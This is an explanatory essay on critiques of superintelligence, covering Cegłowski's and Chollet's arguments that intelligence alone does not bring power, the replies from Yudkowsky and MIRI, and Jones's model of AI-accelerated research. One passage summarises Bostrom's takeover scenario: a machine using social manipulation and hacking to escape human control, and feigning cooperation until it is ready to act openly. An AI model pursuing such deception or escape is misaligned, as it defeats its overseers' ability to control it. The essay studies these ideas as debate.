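# Critiques of superintelligence that say intelligence is only one factor in power

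## What do these critics deny?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who worry about such a machine often argue that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so a machine far more intelligent than humans could come to dominate humans. Some critics dispute that inference. They say that what a mind can do also depends on its surroundings, the experiments it can run, the money and materials it can obtain, and the institutions it has to deal with. The best-known statements of this view are a 2016 talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski and a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet.

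Intelligence, in this debate, means roughly the ability to solve problems across many kinds of task and setting, though several critics deny that it is a single quantity. Power means the ability to change one's environment, including what other people do. It is easy to confuse the two. John Danaher warned against this in *The Singularity* (2012), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, because one might think that something could be extremely intelligent and have no power at all. Superintelligence has stricter and looser definitions. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a strict one, under which a machine must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

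### The case the critics are answering

The Power of Intelligence thesis is the claim that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, so much greater intelligence would bring much greater power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued for it from human history in his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*. He wrote that five million years ago, the successful animals had claws, shells and venom. The ancestors of humans had none of these, and an observer would have had no reason to expect much of them. Yudkowsky credits the brain for the fact that their descendants make steel, manipulate DNA and have walked on the Moon.

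Yudkowsky also answered three common objections. Some people say that professional success takes more than intelligence, and he replied that charisma, like intelligence, resides in the brain. Others say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replied that humans had to invent guns. Others ask where an AI would get money, and he replied that the first humans had no money either, and the species invented it.

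These replies work well against anyone who equates intelligence with book learning, but they are weaker evidence about a single new machine. Guns and money took many people many generations to develop, and the essay mostly treats the species as if it were one agent with one talent. Counting charisma as intelligence also makes the thesis harder to refute, and makes it harder to say whether a machine that excels at mathematics and programming is intelligent in this wider sense. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from January 2017, gives a better reason for grouping these talents together. Humans are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and drugs. Evolution cannot have supplied a separate brain module for each, since there were no submarines to build when human brains evolved, so these skills must depend on some fairly general abilities.

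The 2007 essay lists feats that sound wrong when someone promises them all at once, including a visit to Mars, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and cures for cancer and aging. The critics have in mind the kind of difference that exists between these feats in what they need besides thought. Unlike a proof, a cure requires patients and a laboratory.

In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short answer to a question from the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, that human brain power is arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". Yudkowsky's thesis starts from the origin of human power, while Bostrom's claim is about what most limits civilization now. It therefore concerns the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more would get done if intelligence rose and everything else stayed the same. A person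 could accept that humans owe their power to brains rather than claws and still doubt Bostrom's claim.

The standard account of how a machine would become so intelligent comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chollet includes this condition when quoting Good, but Chalmers leaves it out.

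Chalmers identified a weak point in this argument, which is that it assumes an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this a proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, as Chalmers supposes for the sake of argument, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it started. Good's reasoning doesn't establish which case describes the real world. It also covers only machines designing machines, and doesn't address money, factories or armies.

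Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the explosion and the power together. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary that an online reading group used, lists six skills that would matter most to a machine that wanted to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, for improving itself;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support;
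- hacking, for stealing hardware and money, and again for escaping control;
- technology research, for creating military force and surveillance;
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest.

A machine need not start with all six skills. One that was very good at AI research could use that skill to build the others. In Bostrom's scenario, the machine does this, makes a long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative, and acts openly only when it is ready.

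Bostrom counts a skill as one of these "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A machine can outperform every individual human at hacking, and so be superintelligent in that respect, without being better at it than all the world's security staff and their software put together. Bostrom therefore needs a separate argument to get from superintelligence to superpowers. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists "Superpower" as a separate premise, which states that the machine has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control.

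### The two main critics

Cegłowski is a Polish-born programmer and essayist who runs Pinboard, a bookmarking site. His talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, answered Bostrom's book. He gave it on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a web developers' conference. He began with six premises that he thought Bostrom needed: thinking minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter; many kinds of mind are possible; computers can still get much smaller and faster; an electronic mind would work at electronic speed; and such a mind would want to redesign itself. He mostly accepts the early ones, and in presenting the third he says that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. So the dispute is only partly about whether machines could ever outthink people.

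The objections that follow address different subjects. Some concern power, such as the one about a genius who cannot get his cat into a carrier. Others concern self-improvement, such as the point that nobody can become the best neurosurgeon alive by repeatedly operating on the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery. One concerns motivation and uses the example of a brilliant roommate who mostly played video games. Cegłowski also says that people who cannot build a secure webcam will not manage to program ethics into a self-improving machine, which is, if anything, a reason to worry more. The rest of his arguments do not concern what intelligence can do. They attack the motives and culture of people who believe in superintelligence, whom he compares to a religious movement.

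Chollet created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, and worked at Google when he wrote his essay. He published it on Medium in 2017 as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the title Mind Matters (2018), a news site, used when discussing it. The later title, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, is easier to defend because a single coherent route to an explosion would refute only the original. Chollet was answering Good, whose 1965 passage opens the essay, and the many colleagues who had come to accept Good's idea. He cites a 2015 email survey of AI researchers in which 29 percent called an intelligence explosion "likely" or "highly likely" and a further 21 percent considered it a serious possibility.

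According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who found the essay annoying, Chollet argues that most intelligence resides in culture rather than in individuals, and that there are hard limits to intelligence and to its usefulness. In Aaronson's summary, Chollet also argues that the lives of extremely intelligent people reveal those limits, because their achievements are not correspondingly extraordinary, and that recursive self-improvement is impossible because humans do not do it. These claims rest on the view that intelligence depends on the situation it develops in. In December 2017, Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

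### Two targets

Both critics dispute the claims that intelligence brings power and that intelligence can rapidly increase itself. A critic can reject one of these claims and accept the other.

Some people accept the idea of an intelligence explosion but doubt that it would make a machine so powerful. Danaher describes one such position, which he calls containment: a superhuman machine will come, but its builders can keep it from acting on its goals, for instance by having it only answer questions. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who also questioned how much power intelligence brings. Bostrom says that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity brought humans a spectacular gain. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a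 superintelligence to compare to humans as a human compares to a mouse, but Davis asked whether the comparison might be more like an elephant and a mouse.

Others, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, make the opposite choice and attack the assumptions about growth that rapid self-improvement requires. Someone could agree with Thorstad entirely and still expect human engineers to build superhuman machines over decades, and expect those machines to be very powerful. Yudkowsky's own position does not depend on an intelligence explosion. In his reply to Chollet, he called recursive self-improvement only one input into the question of how fast a system's abilities can grow, and pointed to Go programs that had recently far surpassed human players without redesigning themselves in that sense.

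Chalmers relates the two claims by distinguishing a capacity that amplifies itself (G), such as skill at programming, from a capacity that people care about for its own sake (H), such as doing science, making weapons or taking over the world. If G explodes, H explodes with it only to the extent that the two are correlated. Whether they are is a separate question for every H, and Chalmers says that the answers are not trivial. In these terms, Good's argument is about G, while most of what frightens people is some H. The claim that intelligence brings power is then the claim that G correlates with the H's that matter in a conflict.

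### Three conclusions

Even critics who share a target differ in how much they conclude. It helps to separate three conclusions, each stronger than the last:

1. Intelligence is not sufficient for power. A mind also needs things like information, tools, materials and other people's cooperation.
2. Extra intelligence brings shrinking returns. With everything else fixed, each further gain in intelligence adds less power than the gain before it.
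3. Superintelligence would therefore be neither transformative nor dangerous.

Arguments tend to go wrong at the "therefore" in the third claim. Intelligence may not be sufficient for power, just as a match is not sufficient for a fire without fuel and air, but a match is still dangerous in a hay barn, which has plenty of both. Diminishing returns do not make it much safer, since the first match can burn the barn down even if a second would add almost nothing. In an empty concrete cellar, the match would go out harmlessly. A critic who wants to defend the third claim has to show that the world is more like the cellar. That means showing that the other inputs are scarce, that a superintelligent machine could neither obtain them nor find a way around them, and that its power would level off before it became a threat.

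The two sides nearly agree on the first conclusion. Chollet accuses believers of picturing a "brain in jar" that can grow arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation, and Yudkowsky answers that he knows of no major technical writer in the field, himself and Bostrom included, who claims that problem-solving can happen independently of the environment. Chollet goes a little further in his best-known sentence, which says that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". The words "on its own" express the first conclusion. "Proportionally" suggests the second, though strictly it denies only that power increases in proportion to intelligence. He also writes that better brains "will not qualitatively affect" a process of improvement that civilization began long ago, which is close to the third conclusion.

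Yudkowsky calls this leap the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy. A supernova is not infinitely hot, he says, but nobody survives one in a fireproof suit. He is right about the logic, but the comparison assumes that a superintelligence's power would still be enormous after accounting for all its limits, which is what the two sides disagree about. The third conclusion could therefore still be true, even though a critic who commits the fallacy has not yet justified it.

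AI could also be dangerous without being transformative, or the reverse. Danaher thought that a machine with poor general abilities could pose a significant threat if it were particularly competent at one thing, such as killing people. Despite his scorn, Cegłowski does not deny that AI will be transformative. He told his audience in Zagreb that machine intelligence would affect the world in profound ways, and his online profile now says that he is looking for work with organizations that "recognize the transformative nature of the technology". He rejects the idea of a runaway machine. In 2016, he thought the pressing danger was what people would do to one another with the AI they already had.

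## Do surroundings limit how capable a mind can become?

Chollet thinks that a mind needs tools and materials, and that its surroundings also limit how intelligent it can become. In *François Chollet*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he criticized people who expect an intelligence explosion for treating intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, like the height of a building. In his view, intelligence emerges from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, and nobody can really define it without all three. His 2017 essay compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. If he is right, a machine could not become highly intelligent by redesigning its mind alone, because its body, its upbringing and the problems it faces would have to improve too.

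The essay supports this view with five arguments that differ a lot in strength, based on a theorem, a thought experiment about an octopus, reports of feral children, the lives of very clever people, and the role of civilization.

### No free lunch

Chollet concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence from the "no free lunch" theorem, which he summarizes as "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". In his view, an octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, and a human at being human.

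The theorem is true, but "all possible problems" includes many that nobody will ever face. Suppose someone has seen a coin land heads a thousand times in a row and has to predict the next flip. Only two of the logically possible sequences of 1,001 flips start with a thousand heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If every sequence is equally likely, no method of prediction can beat guessing. But treating every sequence as equally likely amounts to assuming that the coin is fair, and anyone who saw a thousand heads in a row would conclude that it wasn't.

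In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky used Laplace's rule of succession to show how well a method can do without knowing a coin's bias beforehand. The rule starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the chance of heads on the next flip as:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it still gives tails a 1/6 chance. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 0.67. Someone who knew from the start that a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time would predict better than the rule at first, but the rule would nearly catch up within a couple of hundred flips. The rule would also adapt to a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, while a fixed guess of 73 percent would do very badly. On a fair coin, the rule does slightly worse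 than always guessing 50 percent.

Laplace's rule misses some patterns that people notice. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate settles at a one-third chance of heads every time, while a person soon predicts each flip correctly. Yudkowsky therefore ranks methods by the range of regularities they can learn. From lowest to highest, he lists a fixed guess, Laplace's rule, a human, and Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that covers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs. No real computer can run it, but the ranking gives "more general" a clear meaning without requiring any method to succeed on every logically possible problem.

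The theorem therefore doesn't rule out general intelligence in a world with regularities. Yudkowsky's ranking doesn't establish how far humans are from the ideal on problems that matter, a question Chollet took up in 2026.

### Bodies and upbringing

Chollet asked what would happen to a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He doubted that it would survive for more than a few days, because human brains have built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head. He also wrote that feral children, who grow up without human company, can no longer acquire language when they return to civilization, though he admitted that the evidence on this is scarce.

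Yudkowsky didn't see why the octopus mattered. The parts of the brain that move human limbs may well be too specialized to run eight arms, but people learn to fly airplanes, which their ancestors never did, by using the rest of their intelligence and some simple controls. He argued that feral children fail to develop normally because human children have always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. Similarly, the visual part of the brain needs light in childhood to develop well, but he thought this need would have disappeared if a tenth of our ancestors had grown up in the dark. On this account, the feral children's limits come from how human brains evolved, and an engineer designing a different kind of mind might not have to work around them.

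Cegłowski made a related argument based on childhood. Even the most intelligent people are born helpless and need years of contact with the world to develop. Among animals, more intelligent species take longer to grow up, so he suggested that humans would have to look after a young AI for decades before it could enslave anyone.

MIRI answered that machines can collect experience in parallel. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, has had 100,000 patient visits after twenty years. By MIRI's estimate, Britain's National Health Service has that many in 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from a year of its records would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice. This comparison overstates what the system would learn, because records contain only what doctors chose to do and write down, and a system that reads them cannot try another treatment to see what happens.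 Still, Cegłowski's estimate of decades depends on machines being limited, as children are, to one childhood at a time.

Yudkowsky's main example in 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, a new Go program from the AI company DeepMind. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had first learned from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and was far better than any human after three days. No person could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general machine couldn't similarly overtake human knowledge of how to reason or do science.

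The example also gives Chollet some support. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, many times more than a professional plays in a lifetime, so it learned slowly per game even though its training was short. It could play that many only because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Its surroundings mattered a great deal, but they were very easy to reproduce, which isn't true of a sick patient or a government. When the podcast's host raised AlphaGo in 2019, Chollet conceded that very rapid growth in ability was probably possible, to some extent, within a single area.

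Chollet and Yudkowsky both accept that a learner needs some experience to get from general assumptions to a particular skill. Yudkowsky objects to inferring from this that the learner needs so much experience that progress will be slow. If an AI could learn to use an octopus's body in three days, the need for experience would hardly matter. He considers that inference an instance of the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy. Avoiding the fallacy requires estimating how much experience a given skill takes and how fast a machine could get it. Chollet's essay doesn't do this, and Yudkowsky does it only for Go, an unusually favorable case.

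### People with very high IQs

People with exceptionally high IQs mostly lead ordinary lives. If the brain mattered most, Chollet argued, they would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said that many people today are probably as gifted as Einstein but resemble the Einstein who worked as a patent clerk. Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who encountered a big problem at the right time. Without such an encounter, Chollet said, a person has only "potential intelligence".

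*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites two studies to support a similar view. One is Lewis Terman and Melita Oden's 1947 book on a group of about 1,500 gifted Californians. Terman, a psychologist, began selecting them as schoolchildren in 1921, most for IQs of 140 or more. As a group they did well in education and careers, but few became famous and none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman tested as boys and turned down, each later won one.

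The other study, which Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues published in 2023, matched the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men to their scores on a cognitive test they took as military conscripts. Ability and wages were strongly related overall. Above about €60,000 a year, however, average ability leveled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, higher than about 84 percent of the population. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than they did.

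These results are good evidence that luck, background and motivation matter, and that the cleverest person in a country probably isn't running it, but they are poor evidence about how quickly the returns to intelligence shrink. The Swedish study measured how able high earners are, while Chollet's claim is about how much able people achieve. If some men of ordinary ability earn fortunes through luck or family connections, they lower the average ability of top earners, even if extra ability raises everyone's expected wage. Wages are also a rough measure of achievement, since a great mathematician may earn less than a mediocre banker.

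Psychologists calculate IQ from a person's rank in the population, so someone who scores 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone who scores 100. Chollet phrased his claim in terms of whether success grows in proportion to intelligence, and IQ data can't settle that.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that all humans have nearly the same brain. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and it probably contained no complex mechanism that other people lack. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each found in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to favor the parts. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal within a species, and people differ mostly in how well the shared machinery works. Many small genetic differences could still add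 up, but the argument makes the human range look narrow next to the range of machines that engineers might build.

Yudkowsky can easily imagine a world where the mathematician John von Neumann was no more impressive than he actually was, but a much larger and faster brain could accomplish a great deal.

If John von Neumann would have turned out the same whether or not surroundings limit how capable a mind can become, his life is weak evidence on the question. It is also weak evidence for optimists who cite him as proof of what genius can do.

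### Civilization and the desert island

Chollet thinks that most problem-solving happens outside individual brains. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people can solve only fairly narrow problems by themselves, and that civilization solves larger ones using a network of brains together with books, computers and institutions. His essay concludes that civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself.

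Cegłowski illustrated the point with *Gilligan's Island*, an American sitcom about castaways. One of them, the Professor, can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group never manages to build a boat. Similarly, Cegłowski said Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to start making microchips again if they were stranded on a desert island.

MIRI replied that this is backwards, because digital minds can work together more easily than people can. It suggested picturing each blade in a server farm (a thin computer that slots into a rack) as an Einstein, so that a single rack holds several villages of Einsteins. Adding another takes only hardware and a copy of the code. All of them start from humanity's recorded knowledge, and each can quickly pass on what it learns to the rest. Yudkowsky added that human groups combine their abilities badly, citing the chess champion Garry Kasparov's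 win against thousands of people who coordinated online.

A desert island lacks both colleagues and factories, but MIRI's reply addresses only the lack of colleagues. Without pure silicon or the machines that etch it, a million copies of a chip designer could make no more chips there than one could. Copies of one system may also share its mistakes, which colleagues with different training might catch. But an AI would run in a data center, inside an economy that already makes chips, and could rely on that economy as Intel's designers do. The island argument is therefore weak against a machine that can buy what it needs, though it works well against one that must rebuild industry from nothing.

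### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky most often replies to Chollet that the same reasoning would prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also have bodies and environments, but even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, while humans have reached the Moon. This reply works well against any claim that surroundings make differences between brains unimportant.

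It is less convincing as evidence that a better brain would open up another gap of the same size. People had essentially modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. The change came from cumulative culture, the knowledge, tools and practices that people inherit and add to over generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that this inheritance, more than individual cleverness, explains human dominance. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate a local fern called nardoo but did not know how to prepare it safely.

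Defenders can answer that brains themselves differ in their capacity for culture. Psychologists raised chimpanzees in human homes, in much the same surroundings as a human child, and none learned to talk. An AI that learns from text also inherits much of human culture without waiting for generations to pass, though it misses skills that nobody has written down.

Much depends on whether the capacity for culture works like a threshold. If it does, humans have already crossed it, and a better brain might bring only a modest further gain. But the gains could continue if better learners also add to culture faster. Henrich's theory that larger and better-connected populations accumulate knowledge faster gives some reason to expect continued gains from machines. A million AI systems that share what they learn would be such a population, even if no single system were exceptionally intelligent.

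### Chollet's later views

Chollet has since defined intelligence more precisely. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he called for a definition that would allow comparisons between two systems and between machines and humans, and chose how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a 2024 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described intelligence as the ability to adapt to things one was not prepared for, which matters because the world keeps changing. He doesn't reject self-improving machines. His research lab, Ndea, aims to build AI that improves itself through experience, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

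In a 2026 post, Chollet argued that intelligence is a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He said increasing it is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, so at some point further improvement hardly matters. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes the post and reports that Chollet thinks humans are already close to the bound. Chollet grants that machines will have advantages in speed, working memory and recall, but says people can get most of these from external tools.

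Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a few of them at once. He points to AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions too numerous for a person to hold in mind. Chollet could count AlphaFold as another external tool, since people built it and use its results. That argument becomes harder to defend as machines come to work without a person directing them. Even if machines could never learn more efficiently than humans, that would not make them harmless, because they could still run much faster and in many copies.

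Chollet's own tests offer some evidence on how much surroundings matter. ARC-AGI-3, which he launched in March 2026, puts an AI into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions the AI takes with how many people new to the game take. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, but did badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to the setup. The score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history.

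Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further by changing the harness, the software that gives a model information and carries out its actions. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent with the official setup and 95.35 percent with theirs, which reran games with low scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another.

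Chollet is right that the same "brain" can perform very differently in different surroundings. But these surroundings were software, and researchers improved them within months of the test's release, so they were not much of a lasting limit. The scores can't show whether humans are close to the bound, because a score of 100 percent means only that a machine needed no more actions than the human baseline. A machine that learned far more efficiently than people would get the same score.

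## How much can greater intelligence speed up science and technology?

Chollet also argued that science had advanced only linearly, even though he considered it perhaps the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, because it uses its own results to produce more results. He estimated that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was moving not much faster in 2017 than in 1920. He blamed bottlenecks, which are inputs that limit a whole process however much the other inputs improve. For example, researchers need longer training and specialize more narrowly as knowledge grows. If he is right, greater intelligence would mostly shift the delay to another part of the process.

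### Linear progress

Chollet went further and wrote that no complex real-world system can keep multiplying by a constant factor. Yudkowsky replied, in a response that MIRI published, that world GDP plainly refutes this. For the economy to grow exponentially, every necessary input, such as wheat, had to keep up, or people had to find a way to do without it.

GDP is an awkward measure here because it tracks production rather than the speed of discovery, and it grew partly because there were more people and machines. On science, Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent history, but he blamed bureaucracies and didn't expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. Another explanation is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many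 researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved exponentially only because companies kept adding researchers. This supports Chollet on diminishing returns, but it also suggests that a machine would make a difference if it could supply far more research effort at low cost.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two on the blog Windows on Theory. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people profoundly influenced history, and mentioned William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose adult life was rather sad. But he thought science had been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make more progress. For instance, physicists use computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He also thought that simulating more people at higher speed would accelerate discovery even if they were only average, but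 he expected the actual acceleration to come from better tools.

Chollet claims that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times faster and can use computers, but cannot run new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that they might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would have to wait for their programs to run. Even so, they would do fifty years of research in one year. The actual speed-up would depend on how much of AI research consists of thinking.

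### Thinking and waiting

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized what he called "thinkism", the belief that thinking alone solves problems, in a 2008 essay of that name. He argued that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the human body ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. Someone would have to run experiments, and greater intelligence wouldn't make living cells grow faster.

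Cegłowski argues that an AI would need a long childhood because learning takes time. MIRI replies that a machine could learn from a whole health service's records at once. That would give it more experience, but it would still have to wait for long-term results. A year of records contains only one year of follow-up on each patient, so nobody can learn from it what a new drug does after ten years.

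Intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments a project needs, or get more out of each one. MIRI gives the example of software that measures a person's heart rate from a webcam video of their face, using color changes that people can't see. A chemist with a good theory can rule out 990 of 1,000 compounds without testing them. Kelly's argument rules out doing biology entirely by thought, but it leaves open how much faster a brilliant biologist with a laboratory could work.

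### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking of each field how large the marginal returns to intelligence are, and which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he wrote that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that hiring more pilots doesn't help much once the planes run out. Planes and pilots are complementary inputs, so more of one is worth little without more of the other.

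*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five things that Amodei thinks can hold intelligence back:

- experiments take real time;
- some problems need data that nobody has yet;
- some systems are intrinsically complex;
- people may resist a change, or the process may require their involvement;
- physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei doesn't think most of these limits are permanent. He expects them to constrain intelligence heavily at first, but less over time as it finds more ways around them. Cancer researchers already work around slow trials by measuring whether a tumor shrinks instead of waiting years to see who survives. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up.

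Some readers found even that too cautious. They asked why AI would stop at slightly above human level, and how anyone could be confident that no amount of thought would get around a given bottleneck. Robots, for example, might run far more experiments than human technicians can. The objection is reasonable, but some workarounds would take much longer than others. Even if robots ran experiments all night, those that involve breeding mice would still be slowed by the three weeks or so it takes a mouse to produce a litter.

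### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones built a model to answer Amodei's question. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, some for people and some for machines. The speed-up from AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In simplified form, the rate of progress is:

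A × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the amount of work done on a task, and A covers everything else that affects progress. θ (theta) sets how strong the bottlenecks are. If θ were 1, the formula would give an ordinary average, so excellent work on one task could make up for poor work on another. When θ is negative, the tasks with the least output mostly determine the result. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ seemed to be negative in all of them, and was about −1 in the median field.

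A θ of −1 is like a project whose tasks are done one after another, so their times add up. Suppose a project takes twelve months, and AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that take up a third of the time and a third of the budget. (In the model, when a laboratory divides its money optimally, each task's share of the time equals its share of the budget.) Those tasks now take no time, which leaves eight months of work. They also cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend 1.5 times as much on the remaining tasks and finish them 1.5 times as fast. The project then takes five and a third months, so progress is 2.25 times as fast.

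More generally, if s is the share of the original budget spent on tasks AI does not improve, removing the other tasks multiplies the speed by 1/s, and moving their money to the remaining tasks multiplies it by 1/s again. So at θ = −1, even infinitely productive AI can speed up progress by a factor of at most 1/s². Jones works through several cases, starting from American and international figures in which pay is about two-thirds of research spending.

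| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | s | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Everything machines do now, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Everything machines do now, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

Progress depends much more on how many tasks AI takes over than on how well it does them. In the 2.25 case, making the machines 100 times as productive already speeds up progress 2.04 times, so infinite productivity would add very little. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, the limit would rise to 4. For a tenfold speed-up, which is Jones's definition of transformative AI, it would have to take over about half of those tasks, however well it did them.

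The figure of 225 generously assumes that AI makes everything machines do now infinitely productive. That includes the work of microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, which a cleverer computer would not improve that much. If AI improves only half of the machine work and takes over 90 percent of the human tasks, s is 7/30, and the same formula gives a limit of about 18. The model also assumes that doubling the spending on a task doubles its output. That may be roughly true of writing software, but no amount of money makes a five-year clinical trial finish in four months. If extra money couldn't speed up the remaining tasks at all, the limit would be 1/s, which would reduce the original 225 to 15.

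Other assumptions could make the model too pessimistic. Jones holds the research budget, wages and prices fixed, but investors might put much more money into research that had become several times as productive. The model also fixes the tasks, so an AI can't find a new method that makes a slow step unnecessary, although Amodei expects AI to do this. And Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ by comparing research with different people, so the bottlenecks might differ when the machines vary instead. The results describe only the initial speed-up, however. Jones cites evidence that improving chips and sustaining economic growth both get harder over time, which would shrink the gains.

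The model also gives a way to check the guesses from 2017. At θ = −1, making researchers think 1,000 times faster makes progress 50 times faster only if their thinking accounts for about 89 percent of research spending. If it accounts for half, progress is a little under four times as fast. Yudkowsky's guess of 50 therefore looks high for a field that spends as heavily on computers as AI research now does. Chollet's claim that brains are an insignificant bottleneck looks even less plausible, since it would require researchers' thinking to account for almost none of the cost.

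Even if critics are right about strong bottlenecks, the smallest number in the table would still amount to a very large change. Jones considers a rise in productivity growth from 1.8 percent a year to 2.6 percent, which is about 1.44 times as fast. After 150 years, people would be about 50 times as rich as they are now, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

Kording and Marinescu apply the same idea to the whole economy, which they divide into intelligence work and physical work. If the two kinds of work are complements, the gains from adding intelligence level off however fast AI improves, which they call intelligence saturation. The gains need not level off if intelligence work can replace physical work. For their main scenario, they borrowed a figure for how easily manufacturers can replace workers with machines, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't establish that the economy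 works this way.

### Mathematics and laboratory science

Jones predicted in September 2025 that very capable AI could enormously speed up fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly. Events in 2026 provide an early test of the prediction about mathematics.

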